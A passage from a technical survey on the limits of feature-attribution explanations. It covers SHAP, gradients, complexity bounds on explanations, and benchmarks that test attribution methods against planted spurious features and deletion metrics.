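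The proof changes one component in tiny intervals around the random points and restores its average elsewhere. As written, the proof's change can push the model's output outside the permitted range at other inputs, but spreading it over all the components avoids this. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues attribute the failure to possible instability in the scores, which can occur even when features don't interact.

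Scores at more inputs do not necessarily help, because each one fixes only another point on a component's curve, and a deep tree can still jump between those points. Günther and colleagues make the stronger claim that combining uninformative explanations never makes them informative. Surgery at several points supports this for gradients, but the claim fails for some other kinds of explanation. Suppose a model returns the product $st$ at almost every input, where $s$ and $t$ are each 1 or $-1$. If one explanation reveals $s$ and another reveals $t$, neither determines that output alone, but the two together do.

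Strongly related features cause a different problem. Suppose the model is constant within each cell of a known grid on the unit square. SHAP is informative for this class of models if the data cover the whole square and $n$ is large enough. But if the two features are always equal, all real inputs lie on the diagonal. SHAP's marginal average also depends on cells away from the diagonal, where the model can take any value without affecting a real prediction. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is then uninformative for grid functions with an average output of zero.

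For trees of limited depth, the positive result comes from completeness. A tree that needs all its leaves to fit the random points has none left to correct its average output, so some labellings are consistent with the prediction but not with the scores.

### How much a drop in complexity is worth

An explanation counts as "informative" if it reduces complexity at all, so it may contain very little information. In the line example, let the inputs again be uniform on $[-1, 1]$, with a prediction of 0 at 0. This time the reader knows that the slope stays between $-1$ and $1$ and changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. Before the explanation, the complexity for one random point is 0.5. The reader then learns that the gradient at 0 is zero.

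| Limit on the change in slope, $\beta$ | Complexity after the explanation | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.167 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.452 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.4995 | 0.1% |

If the gradient is zero, the output at a distance $t$ stays within $\beta t^2/2$ of the prediction. With $\beta = 1000$, the slope can reach its maximum after a distance of 0.001, and beyond that the output can vary almost as freely as it could without the zero-gradient constraint. By the definition, the explanation is informative in all four rows.

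The positive result for trees may be even weaker. Its proof shows a drop only when at least $2^K$ random points land in particular small boxes with particular labels, where $K$ is the maximum depth. For a depth of 10, that means at least 1,024 labels, and the chance that all of them match is at most 1 in $2^{1024}$. The true drop could be much larger than the theorem guarantees.

Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they need a way to measure how much information an explanation provides. They also note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a limit on $\beta$ need not exclude every useful model.

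The negative results have the opposite weakness, because an explanation can contain a useful fact and still count as uninformative. Anchors are the clearest example. Suppose the model can be a tree of any depth and an anchor covers half the population. If the anchor's precision is 100%, the complexity falls from 1 to 0.75, because the tree can no longer fit the wrong label at points inside the box. At 99.9% precision, it doesn't fall at all, because the tree can put its exceptions in tiny boxes around the random points that need them.

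But a 99.9% anchor is still useful, because anyone who predicts that a random person from the box gets the same decision as $x_0$ will be right 999 times in 1,000. Meanwhile, a perfect anchor that covers one person in a million is informative, although it lowers the complexity only to 0.9999995.

SHAP can also reveal such a fact. If the outputs lie between $-1$ and 1 and the scores imply an average output of 0.999, then at least 99.9% of inputs must have a positive output. Under the definition, these scores still count as uninformative for trees of any depth.

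This happens because, in computing Rademacher complexity, we choose the best-fitting function after drawing the points. If an explanation allows rare exceptions, every point in a finite list could be one, so the explanation places no limit on the function at those points. The definition thus suits readers who need a guarantee about a particular person, such as an applicant planning their next application, but it is too strict for an analyst who wants to know what usually happens. In their later paper, Günther and colleagues call informativeness a necessary condition because an uninformative explanation does not robustly describe the model's behaviour. That seems right for guarantees, but not for statements about probabilities.

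### What a gradient reveals about small changes

The negative result for gradients appears to conflict with Proposition 3.5 of Bilodeau and colleagues. That proposition concerns the earlier task of distinguishing models whose output changes by at most $\varepsilon\delta/2$ from models whose output changes by more than $\varepsilon\delta$ when feature $j$ moves within a radius $\delta$ of its current value. According to the proposition, for any class of functions that have a gradient at $x$ and every $\varepsilon$, there is a radius $\delta$ at which a test that uses only the gradient is always right.

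Read literally, the proposition requires one radius to work for every model in the class. For the class of all differentiable functions, this is impossible. Whatever radius the user chooses, the class contains the function

$$f(t) = 2\varepsilon\delta \sin^2(\pi t/\delta),$$

where $t$ is the change in feature $j$. It is flat at $t = 0$ but rises to $2\varepsilon\delta$ halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood. The constant function 0 has the same gradient and belongs to the other group, so no test that sees only the gradient can be right about both.

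The proof in the appendix takes $\delta$ from the limit that defines the gradient of a single function $f$, so the radius depends on the model. The proof therefore supports only the weaker claim that, for each model, the gradient gives the right answer once the radius is small enough. A user who doesn't know the model doesn't know how small the radius must be. This agrees with Günther and colleagues, whose surgery puts the model's other behaviour just outside whatever tiny region the gradient describes.

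A limit on curvature reconciles the two papers. By the earlier calculation, if slopes change at a rate of at most $M$, the gradient separates the two groups perfectly at any radius below $\varepsilon/(2M)$. One radius then works for the whole class, because a model that is flat at the input cannot rise fast enough to fit a bump within that radius. The limit $M$ is the same kind of condition as $\beta$ in the informativeness theorem.

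Bilodeau and colleagues state in Proposition 3.6, the other half of their comparison, that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on the same question if the class contains all piecewise-linear functions with a gradient at $x$. But this class also includes functions that are flat at $x$ and have a tent-shaped bump inside the radius, so the gradient does no better than guessing on it either. The two propositions therefore don't establish that the gradient beats SHAP on this class.

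The gradient has an advantage when curvature is limited. In the earlier example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave a score of 0 to both the constant function 0 and the line $1000t$. Both functions satisfy any limit on curvature because they have none, but their gradients differ, at 0 and 1000. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $M = 10$, the gradient test is reliable for any radius below 0.05, which may be much smaller than the change an applicant needs to get a loan.

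## Why a short explanation cannot capture a complex model exactly

Most of the theorems so far concern explanations of a particular form, such as SHAP scores or anchors. Other results limit what an explanation of a given length can achieve in any form, including prose and computer code.

### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but one line of code with a loop produces it, so its complexity is tiny. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences of that length. Fewer than one sequence in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

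The complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length of the shortest program that returns $f(x)$ for every input $x$. Switching to another programming language changes $K(f)$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the languages. No algorithm can compute $K(f)$ for every $f$. Any program we find that computes $f$ gives an upper limit on $K(f)$, but we can rarely rule out a shorter one.

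A model with 20 yes/no features and a yes/no output has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A table of all the outputs takes about a million bits, and most functions of this kind can't be described much more briefly. Some can, such as the rule "approve if at least 12 features are yes."

### A shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation of $f$ as another function $g$ that people can use in its place.

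**Theorem (complexity gap).** If $K(g) < K(f)$, there is an input $x$ with $f(x) \neq g(x)$.

Suppose $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input. The shortest program for $g$ would then also compute $f$, so $f$ would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is a contradiction. (Rao requires $K(g)$ to be smaller by some constant, but the proof doesn't need this.)

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and the disagreement it guarantees can be trivial. Suppose a lender's model follows the rule of 12 yes answers but refuses one qualifying combination of answers, picked at random. A program for the model has to store that exception, which usually takes about 20 extra bits. The rule without the exception is shorter and is wrong for one combination in 1,048,576, so it is never wrong in practice if no applicant has that combination.

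Rao also shows that the worst error is at least the smallest possible distance between an output of $f$ and a different output. For yes/no outputs, this means at least one mistake. For prices or probabilities, the bound is zero because two different outputs can be arbitrarily close. Rao relies on this bound to claim that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error all at once.

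Rao's argument gives a stronger result for functions picked at random. With 20 yes/no features, every explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits almost certainly gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. Rao states this for explanations nearly as long as the full table, which is too strong, because an explanation that stores three quarters of the table and answers "no" to everything else is wrong for only about an eighth of the inputs. In any case, a trained model that predicts new cases well is not a random function, since it must have learned some regularity.

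### How length grows with the number of features

Rao's next bound allows an error of up to $\delta$ on every input. Suppose each of the $d$ features lies between 0 and 1 and the model is $L$-Lipschitz. We can divide the input space into small cubes and list the model's output at the centre of each. With $m$ cubes along each side, no point is further than $\sqrt d/(2m)$ from the centre of its cube, so the error is at most $L\sqrt d/(2m)$. Choosing $m$ large enough to bring this below $\delta$ gives an explanation whose length is at most of the order of

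$$\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^{d} \log \frac{L}{\delta}.$$

For a fixed number of features, this is a polynomial in $1/\delta$, but it grows exponentially with the number of features. The table shows how many cubes the method needs when $L = 1$.

| Features | Cubes for an error of 0.1 | Cubes for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 64 | 225 |
| 5 | 248,832 | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 trillion |

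These figures are upper limits, and many models need far less. The average of ten features, for example, is Lipschitz and takes one line to describe. Rao also states a lower bound for every Lipschitz function, but a constant function is a counterexample because a single number describes it exactly.

A counting argument shows that some Lipschitz functions need very long explanations. We can divide the ten-feature space into $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 cubes and give the function either a bump or a dent of size 0.125 in each, without exceeding the limit $L = 1$. No explanation can be within 0.1 of both a bump and a dent in the same place, so every pattern of bumps and dents needs its own explanation. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ patterns, so most need explanations about a million bits long.

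Real data often fill only a small part of the input space. Rao shows that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the exponent is the dimension of that surface. For images with 1,000 pixels, the exponent might be 10 instead of 1,000, although the last row of the table shows that even 10 can be large.

Local explanations can be much shorter. Rao claims that within a radius $r$ of the explained input, the length needs to grow only with $\log(Lr/\delta)$, but the proof works only for a radius of up to $\delta/L$. Within that radius, the output changes by at most $\delta$, so a single number is enough. That number is the prediction, which the applicant already knows. For a larger radius, Rao divides the neighbourhood into smaller regions but doesn't count the length needed to store a value for each, and including it makes the total length grow exponentially again.

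Tangent planes are a better argument for local explanations. With ten features, a tangent plane takes only 11 numbers to describe. If the model's slope changes at a rate of at most 1, the plane stays within 0.1 of the model's output at every input within about 0.45 of the point where it touches.

### Good performance in a complex environment

Suzuki and Wang extend the argument to systems with random outputs, such as language models and image generators. They prove that a system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and interpretable by people. Since interpretability is hard to define, they replace it with shortness, which they consider necessary for it.

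Let $X$ be an input and $Y$ the desired output, and let $Q(Y \mid X)$ be the probability that the AI system produces this output. With lengths in bits, the inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell_X + 2\log_2(\ell_X + 1)\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(Y \mid X)\bigr] + c.$$

- The first term is the expected *log-perplexity*, which measures performance. It is 0 if the system is certain to produce the desired output, and it rises by one bit each time the probability halves.
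- $\ell_X$ is the length of a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to $X$. From this explanation, a fixed program must be able to compute the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.
- $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the desired output when given the input. Its average measures the complexity of the environment.
- $c$ is a constant that is the same for every AI system, input and output.

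The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Anyone who has the explanation can work out the system's probabilities and give likely outputs short codes. A standard method gives an output with probability $q$ a code of at most $-\log_2 q + 4$ bits. The explanation followed by this code is a program for the output, so the two together cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program. The logarithm of $\ell_X$ accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

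Suppose a user asks for the full text of a particular law, and the shortest program that outputs that text is 100,000 bits long. If the system recites the law correctly half the time, its log-perplexity is 1 bit. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation must then be almost 100,000 bits long, or about 14,000 characters at 7 bits each, so in effect it has to contain the law.

If the user asks for 100,000 coin tosses, almost every possible answer again has a complexity of about 100,000 bits, but "each toss is heads with probability ½" is a completely faithful explanation of an ideal system. This is consistent with the inequality because the system gives each sequence a probability of only $2^{-100{,}000}$, so the log-perplexity is 100,000 bits.

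Complex outputs alone don't force an explanation to be long. No system can have an expected log-perplexity below the entropy of the outputs, which measures how unpredictable they are. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that, up to a constant, the expected complexity exceeds the entropy by at most $K(P)$, the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities. So the inequality can require a long explanation only if describing the true probabilities takes a long program.

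The gap between a message's complexity and its source's entropy can be very large. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the example of a source with only two possible messages, whose entropy is at most one bit although each message can be as complex as we like. In the extreme case there is only one possible message, as with the law. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that the probabilities are then at least as complex as the message, because a program given the probabilities can search for the message with probability 1.

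Complex probabilities also do not guarantee that a system that performs well needs a long explanation. Suzuki and Wang start with a simple distribution and shift a tiny amount of probability between two outputs, one of which is very complex. Any program for the new distribution must be long, because the complex output can be recovered from it. Yet a system that ignores the shift performs almost as well as possible and has a short, completely faithful explanation. They therefore measure the environment by the complexity of its outputs instead of its probabilities.

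### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality never requires an explanation to be much longer than the output it explains, because a program can always store the output. For a loan decision or a yes/no diagnosis, the output is one bit, which is smaller than the constant in the inequality. The theorem therefore places no limit on explanations of models that make such decisions, and most of the earlier theorems were about models of this kind. Suzuki and Wang note that one can lengthen the output by counting a network's internal values as part of it, but few loan applicants want those values explained.

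Complete faithfulness is also such a strict standard that an explanation fails it by getting a single probability wrong by one part in a billion. Suzuki and Wang treat only complete faithfulness and leave limits on less faithful explanations to future work. They recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application.

The inequality does limit some approximate explanations. A short explanation that gives a probability for every output is itself a model, so the inequality applies to it. An explanation of 1,000 characters has only 7,000 bits, so its log-perplexity as a predictor of the law's text would be at least about 93,000 bits. Such an explanation can't replace the system, but "it usually recites the law word for word" is short, true and probably all that the user wants to know.

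### Is length a fair measure of what people can understand?

Suzuki and Wang defend their use of length with figures on human reading and memory. A file containing a language model's weights and code is a completely faithful explanation of the model. A model with 7 billion weights stored at 8 bits each needs a file of 56 billion bits. A person reading at normal speed day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the file would take about 14 years to read. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

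The size of the file is only an upper limit on the model's complexity. A program that retrains the model from the same data and random seed also describes it, and could be much shorter than the weights if the dataset is small, but it would hardly help anyone understand the model. Similarly, a program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation fits on a few pages, but nobody could finish running it. Suzuki and Wang list running time among the things their theory leaves out.

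These examples show that a short explanation can be useless, but the theorem requires only that people cannot understand a very long one. Suzuki and Wang address the objection that a long text may be easy to follow if it is repetitive. They reply that a repetitive text, like the million repetitions of "01", has a short equivalent, so if no short explanation exists, no repetitive one does either.

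Shared knowledge is a more serious problem. A lawyer with the statute book at hand can recover all 100,000 bits of the law from its title. The theory can account for this by including the statute book in the program that interprets explanations, but the constant $c$ may then be as large as the book. The inequality is therefore informative only about explanations that are long compared with what the reader already knows.

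People can also use a long explanation without reading all of it. A balanced decision tree with a million leaves would fill many books, but a person can use it to decide one case by answering about 20 questions, so its depth matters more than its length for this purpose.

### When a small decision tree is enough

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a shallow decision tree can agree with a yes/no classifier on nearly all inputs. The user first chooses a class of simple questions for the tree to use, which must have a finite *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of points that the questions can split in every possible way. It is 3 for questions about which side of a straight line a point is on.

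Their theorem is that exactly one of three cases holds. A classifier that returns "yes" inside a disc of radius 1 and "no" outside it illustrates all three:

- **No tree is accurate enough.** If the questions can only be about the horizontal position, no tree can tell apart two points directly above each other. For some data, the error stays large at any depth.
- **Accurate trees exist, but their depth has no limit.** If the questions can use any straight line, trees can reach any accuracy. But the closer the data crowd around the circle, the more lines a tree needs.
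- **One depth is enough for all data and any accuracy.** Suppose no data fall in a ring of width 0.1 just outside the disc. A regular octagon fits around the disc and inside the ring's outer edge, so eight questions classify every point correctly. With a ring of width 0.01, it takes 23.

Bressan and colleagues rule out a fourth case, in which the depth grows slowly as the user demands more accuracy. Suppose that, for some fixed depth, every data distribution has a tree of that depth that is wrong at most 40% of the time. Then for any finite set of points, some random mixture of these trees is right at least 60% of the time at every point. A majority vote among trees from the mixture is right on the whole set, and the number of trees needed does not grow with the number of points. Attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, and so on, combines the vote into one tree of fixed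 depth. Because a large enough sample of points can stand in for the whole distribution at any accuracy, this depth is enough however much accuracy the user demands.

If no single depth works for every distribution, then each depth fails on some distribution. Mixing these distributions with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on produces one distribution on which no depth limit is enough.

Unlike the exact theorems, this result allows errors, and it shows a complicated classifier can have a shallow approximation. But the tree's fixed depth may be far too large for a person to follow, and Bressan and colleagues do not study how to find the tree. The right tree may also change with the data and the accuracy required.

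Whether a tree of limited depth can approximate a model also depends on which tests the tree can use. The disc can be described very briefly as all points at most 1 from the centre, but without a gap in the data, no tree of limited depth can approximate it with straight-line splits. If the tree can test a point's distance from the centre, one split is enough.

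## What tests on trained models show

The theorems prove that explanations can fail on some models, but training may rarely produce such models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ordinary networks, changed one feature at a time, and compared the effect on the output with the effect implied by the scores.

### Scores against small changes

Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables on wines, credit applicants, chess outcomes, bacterial proteins and abalone, and three were sets of small images of handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects and animals. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained predictions for 20 test inputs.

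The researchers determined the right answers by moving a feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recording the output along the way. In the recourse task, the user judges whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it. In the spurious-feature task, the user judges whether the output varies more than in 80% of comparable cases. The user answers yes if the score (or its absolute value, in the second task) exceeds a threshold, and the researchers tried 40 thresholds.

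SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but in many cases they were also no better than guessing. On images, all five methods were close to chance.

This is strong evidence against reading the sign of a SHAP score as the direction of a feature's effect, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about direction. The earlier straight-line example showed that even a linear model's SHAP score has the wrong sign whenever the feature is below average, so SHAP would do no better than chance on the recourse test for such a model, at any threshold.

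The same reasoning may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No input lies below the minimum, so for a linear model the score never has the wrong sign. The spurious-feature task ignores signs, which makes the near-chance results there harder to attribute to wrong signs.

The image results are difficult to apply to real uses of attribution. Each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers sampled only ten pixels at a time. In practice, people look at highlighted regions, and few want to know whether brightening one pixel by a tenth would alter a diagnosis. The networks were also small by current standards and reached 80% accuracy on the images of objects and animals.

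### Planted faults

Changing one feature shows how the output responds to that feature, but not what the network relies on overall. To know in advance what the network relies on, researchers plant a clue in the training data. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), an early benchmark of this kind, found that certain methods gave too much credit to unimportant features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) objects that a planted clue is not a valid test if the network can predict the label without it. If the object and the background of a picture both predict the label, a network may use only the background, and a method would then be correct to ignore the object.

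Zhou and colleagues tested attribution methods on networks that had only one useful clue to learn from. They took photographs of two similar bird species, replaced the labels with random ones, and then altered every image with a positive label in the same way, for instance with a watermark or a blur. Only the alteration predicts the label, so a network with high accuracy must rely on it. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69%, but a random map would have scored 40%, because the regions covered 40% of the image on average.

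Some of the missing 31% may be faithful, because SHAP explains the network's confidence rather than its decision. High accuracy shows that the alteration determines the decision, but other pixels can still move the confidence from, say, 97% to 99%.

SHAP did better with watermarks than with other alterations. Its attribution to the watermark rose steadily during training as the network became more accurate. It also rose with the size of the watermark's text, which is less encouraging, because people need the most help with faults that are hard to see. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. When a network predicts "negative" because there is no watermark, the picture contains nothing to highlight.

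The same study tested *attention*, the weights that some text models put on each word when combining the words of a sentence. People sometimes read these weights as an explanation. In a set of beer reviews, the only clue to the label was whether the articles were all "the" or all "a". The model was more than 97% accurate, yet the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words.

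Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a fault nobody suspects. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, and kept the networks that had clearly learned the shortcut. They also trained networks that did not use it. The table compares each method's map for tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and unrelated images score close to 0.

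| Images | Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand X-rays | gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| hand X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| knee X-rays | gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| knee X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| dogs | gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| dogs | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network ignores it. On dogs, the gradient highlights the tag slightly more when the network ignores it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

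Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who weren't warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps raised doubts, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who were warned and also used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names.

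### Where attributions beat chance

An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On such images, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps of faulty and sound networks were only weakly similar, but people could not tell from the maps that anything was wrong. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classifier could detect the difference. They added a small square, a stripe or noise to one class in two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. For each of these shortcuts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to recognise the faulty networks from Integrated Gradients maps and tested it on 60 networks it had not seen.

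On the two image collections, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for dSprites and 99% to 100% for 3dshapes. Guessing would be right half the time. Even when the images came from an unaffected class and did not contain the shortcut, the classifier was right 59% to 69% of the time for dSprites and at least 98% for 3dshapes.

Integrated Gradients is complete and linear, so this result is a clear case of such a method beating chance on trained models. The result is consistent with the random-guessing theorem because the classifier had to succeed only on networks from one training procedure, not on every model in a rich class. It also supports the idea that training produces models that are easier to explain than the worst case.

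The practical value is less clear. Cardozo and colleagues point out that people often cannot see the difference that the classifier uses. The classifier also had to learn from 140 networks whose faults were known, and planting a shortcut in 70 networks requires already knowing what to look for.

People can spot a shortcut by eye when it is easy to see. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A viewer needs no special training to notice that a map highlights the snow and not the animal. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' advice to use attributions on images that contain a visible feature, to confirm a suspicion that the model relies on it.

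### Why deletion is a poor test

Most real models have no planted clue, so one alternative is to compare the maps with the judgement of experts. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a chest X-ray benchmark in which all seven methods tested did significantly worse than radiologists. But agreement with experts measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a network relied on the hospital's watermark, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the watermark and score very poorly.

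The usual alternative is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two features is present, and both are present. Deleting one leaves the output at 1, so whichever feature is deleted first appears useless. Zhou and colleagues give this example and also criticise a variant that deletes the features from the training data and trains a new model. In that variant, many popular methods did no better than random rankings. But if $x_2$ carries the same information as $x_1$, a new model can be just as accurate without $x_1$, and a correct explanation of the old model, which used $x_1$, will then fail the test.

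Deletion tests also have to replace the deleted feature with something. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 5)$. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 5 and setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it by 3, so $x_2$ should rank first. If we add the same amount of noise to each feature, $x_1$ changes the output three times as much and should rank first. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar split for linear models, where filling with zeros favours Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and Gradient × Input, and adding noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. This matches the pattern Han and colleagues found in their experiments on small tabular networks.

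Picard and colleagues then compared more than 15 methods on a large image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. A related test, insertion, starts with an image made only of replacement pixels and adds the highest-ranked original pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but this was because the test mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image look normal again. About 80% of the insertion score builds up while the image is still very unlike the training data.

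Good replacement pixels would remove information without making the image strange, but none of the existing kinds tested did both. For most kinds, the network even confidently assigned a class to images made entirely of replacement pixels. One proposed alternative is to compute an image for each network that activates none of the features in its second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off, but each network then has its own test.

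Tests that keep some pixels can mislead as badly as tests that delete them. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) started with a picture to which a network gave a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". By choosing which pixels to keep and turning the rest grey, they raised the average probability of "frog" to 0.71. The positions of the grey pixels can themselves act as a signal, so a method that passes the usual test might be able to "justify" almost any label. Gupta and colleagues therefore also require that a method fail to justify labels to which the network gives a low probability.

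Different metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two common metrics are *sufficiency*, which measures how little the output falls when only the chosen features are kept, and *comprehensiveness*, which measures how far it falls when those features are removed. Suppose $f = 0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, where the output is 1, and removed features are set to zero. One explanation names $x_1$ and another names $x_2$. Keeping only $x_1$ lowers the output to 0.4, while keeping only $x_2$ lowers it to 0, so the first explanation scores better on sufficiency. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output to 0.6, while removing $x_2$ lowers it to 0.4, so the second scores better on comprehensiveness.

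| Explanation | Output with only this feature | Output without it |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency favours $x_1$, and comprehensiveness favours $x_2$. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that these two metrics and a third, *infidelity*, can each reverse the others' rankings. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. The paper concludes that the choice of metric needs to be justified by the explanation's purpose. In the example, sufficiency is the right metric for finding the single feature that most supports the output on its own, and comprehensiveness is right for finding the one whose removal would lower the output most.

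### Attributions for language models

Recent work on language models scores the words or word fragments of a prompt, and mostly relies on the same metrics. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models and seven prompts using infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that combining ordinary scores into a graph beat a simpler way of using them in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. These comparisons measured the improvement by changing the input, so they have the same weaknesses as deletion tests.

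Text also creates new problems for these tests:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that replacing words with a mask symbol is a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. Otherwise the model may be reacting to the symbol.
- **Memory.** In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), deleting source sentences had a limited effect, because a language model can write plausible text from memory. A sentence can therefore look unimportant although the model used it when it was there.
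- **Unequal deletions.** Some methods concentrate their scores on a few words and others spread them widely, so a test that deletes words in proportion to their scores removes more text for some methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this. It finds that some methods pick out a compact set of words that is enough for the output, while others find evidence spread across the text or give high scores almost everywhere.

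A more direct test changes something inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features that researchers had extracted from a language model's internal activity. The size of a feature's SHAP score correlated at 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of changing that feature, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on for any one feature. The scores did not predict the direction of the effect, with a correlation of −0.05 in the linear version of the experiment. The linear model's own weights predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

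Researchers have also used tests with known answers to check explanations that language models write about other models. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) removes the most important feature from a classifier, such as glucose from a model that predicts diabetes. Any explanation that says the new classifier relied on glucose must be wrong, but a language model is likely to name it anyway because glucose is medically linked to diabetes. This test distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility more clearly than a deletion test does.

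### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Differences in the scores themselves did not concern them, since nearly all of them thought that scores from different methods were not comparable.

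Krishna and colleagues found that six explanation methods often disagreed when tested on four datasets and eight models. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

When methods disagree, they cannot all be right about the same question, but each may be right about a different one. The gradient and SHAP, for example, score the product $x_1x_2$ differently because they measure different things. If a bank wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant, and two methods seem to give opposite answers, at least one of them is misleading on that question, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Using the same method throughout does not guarantee consistency either. *Hypothesis Class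 Determines Explanation* (2026) examines how models that make the same predictions can still get different SHAP scores.

*XALIGN* (2026), which compares two versions of SHAP with LIME, treats agreement between methods as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the relationship is correct or causal. Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets them control the amount of disagreement when they train a model.

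Explanation methods can agree simply because they share a rule. For example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on $f_{\text{up}}$ and $f_{\text{down}}$ from the random-guessing theorem, but a user who compared them still would not know whether to raise or lower the feature.

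## Ways to obtain explanations with guarantees

An explanation can come with a guarantee if it answers a narrow question, describes a simple enough model or makes a claim about a whole region of inputs. Developers can also train a model so that other people can check its explanations, and researchers can examine a network's internal workings as well as its outputs. Each approach avoids some of the impossibility theorems but has drawbacks.

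### Asking the model directly

The random-guessing theorem concerns users who see only the scores. Anyone who can run the model can test its behavior directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove how well this works for spurious features. For example, to check whether brightening a watermark raises the predicted risk of disease, an auditor can brighten it by random amounts up to $\delta$, run the model each time, and report a problem if the predicted risk ever rises.

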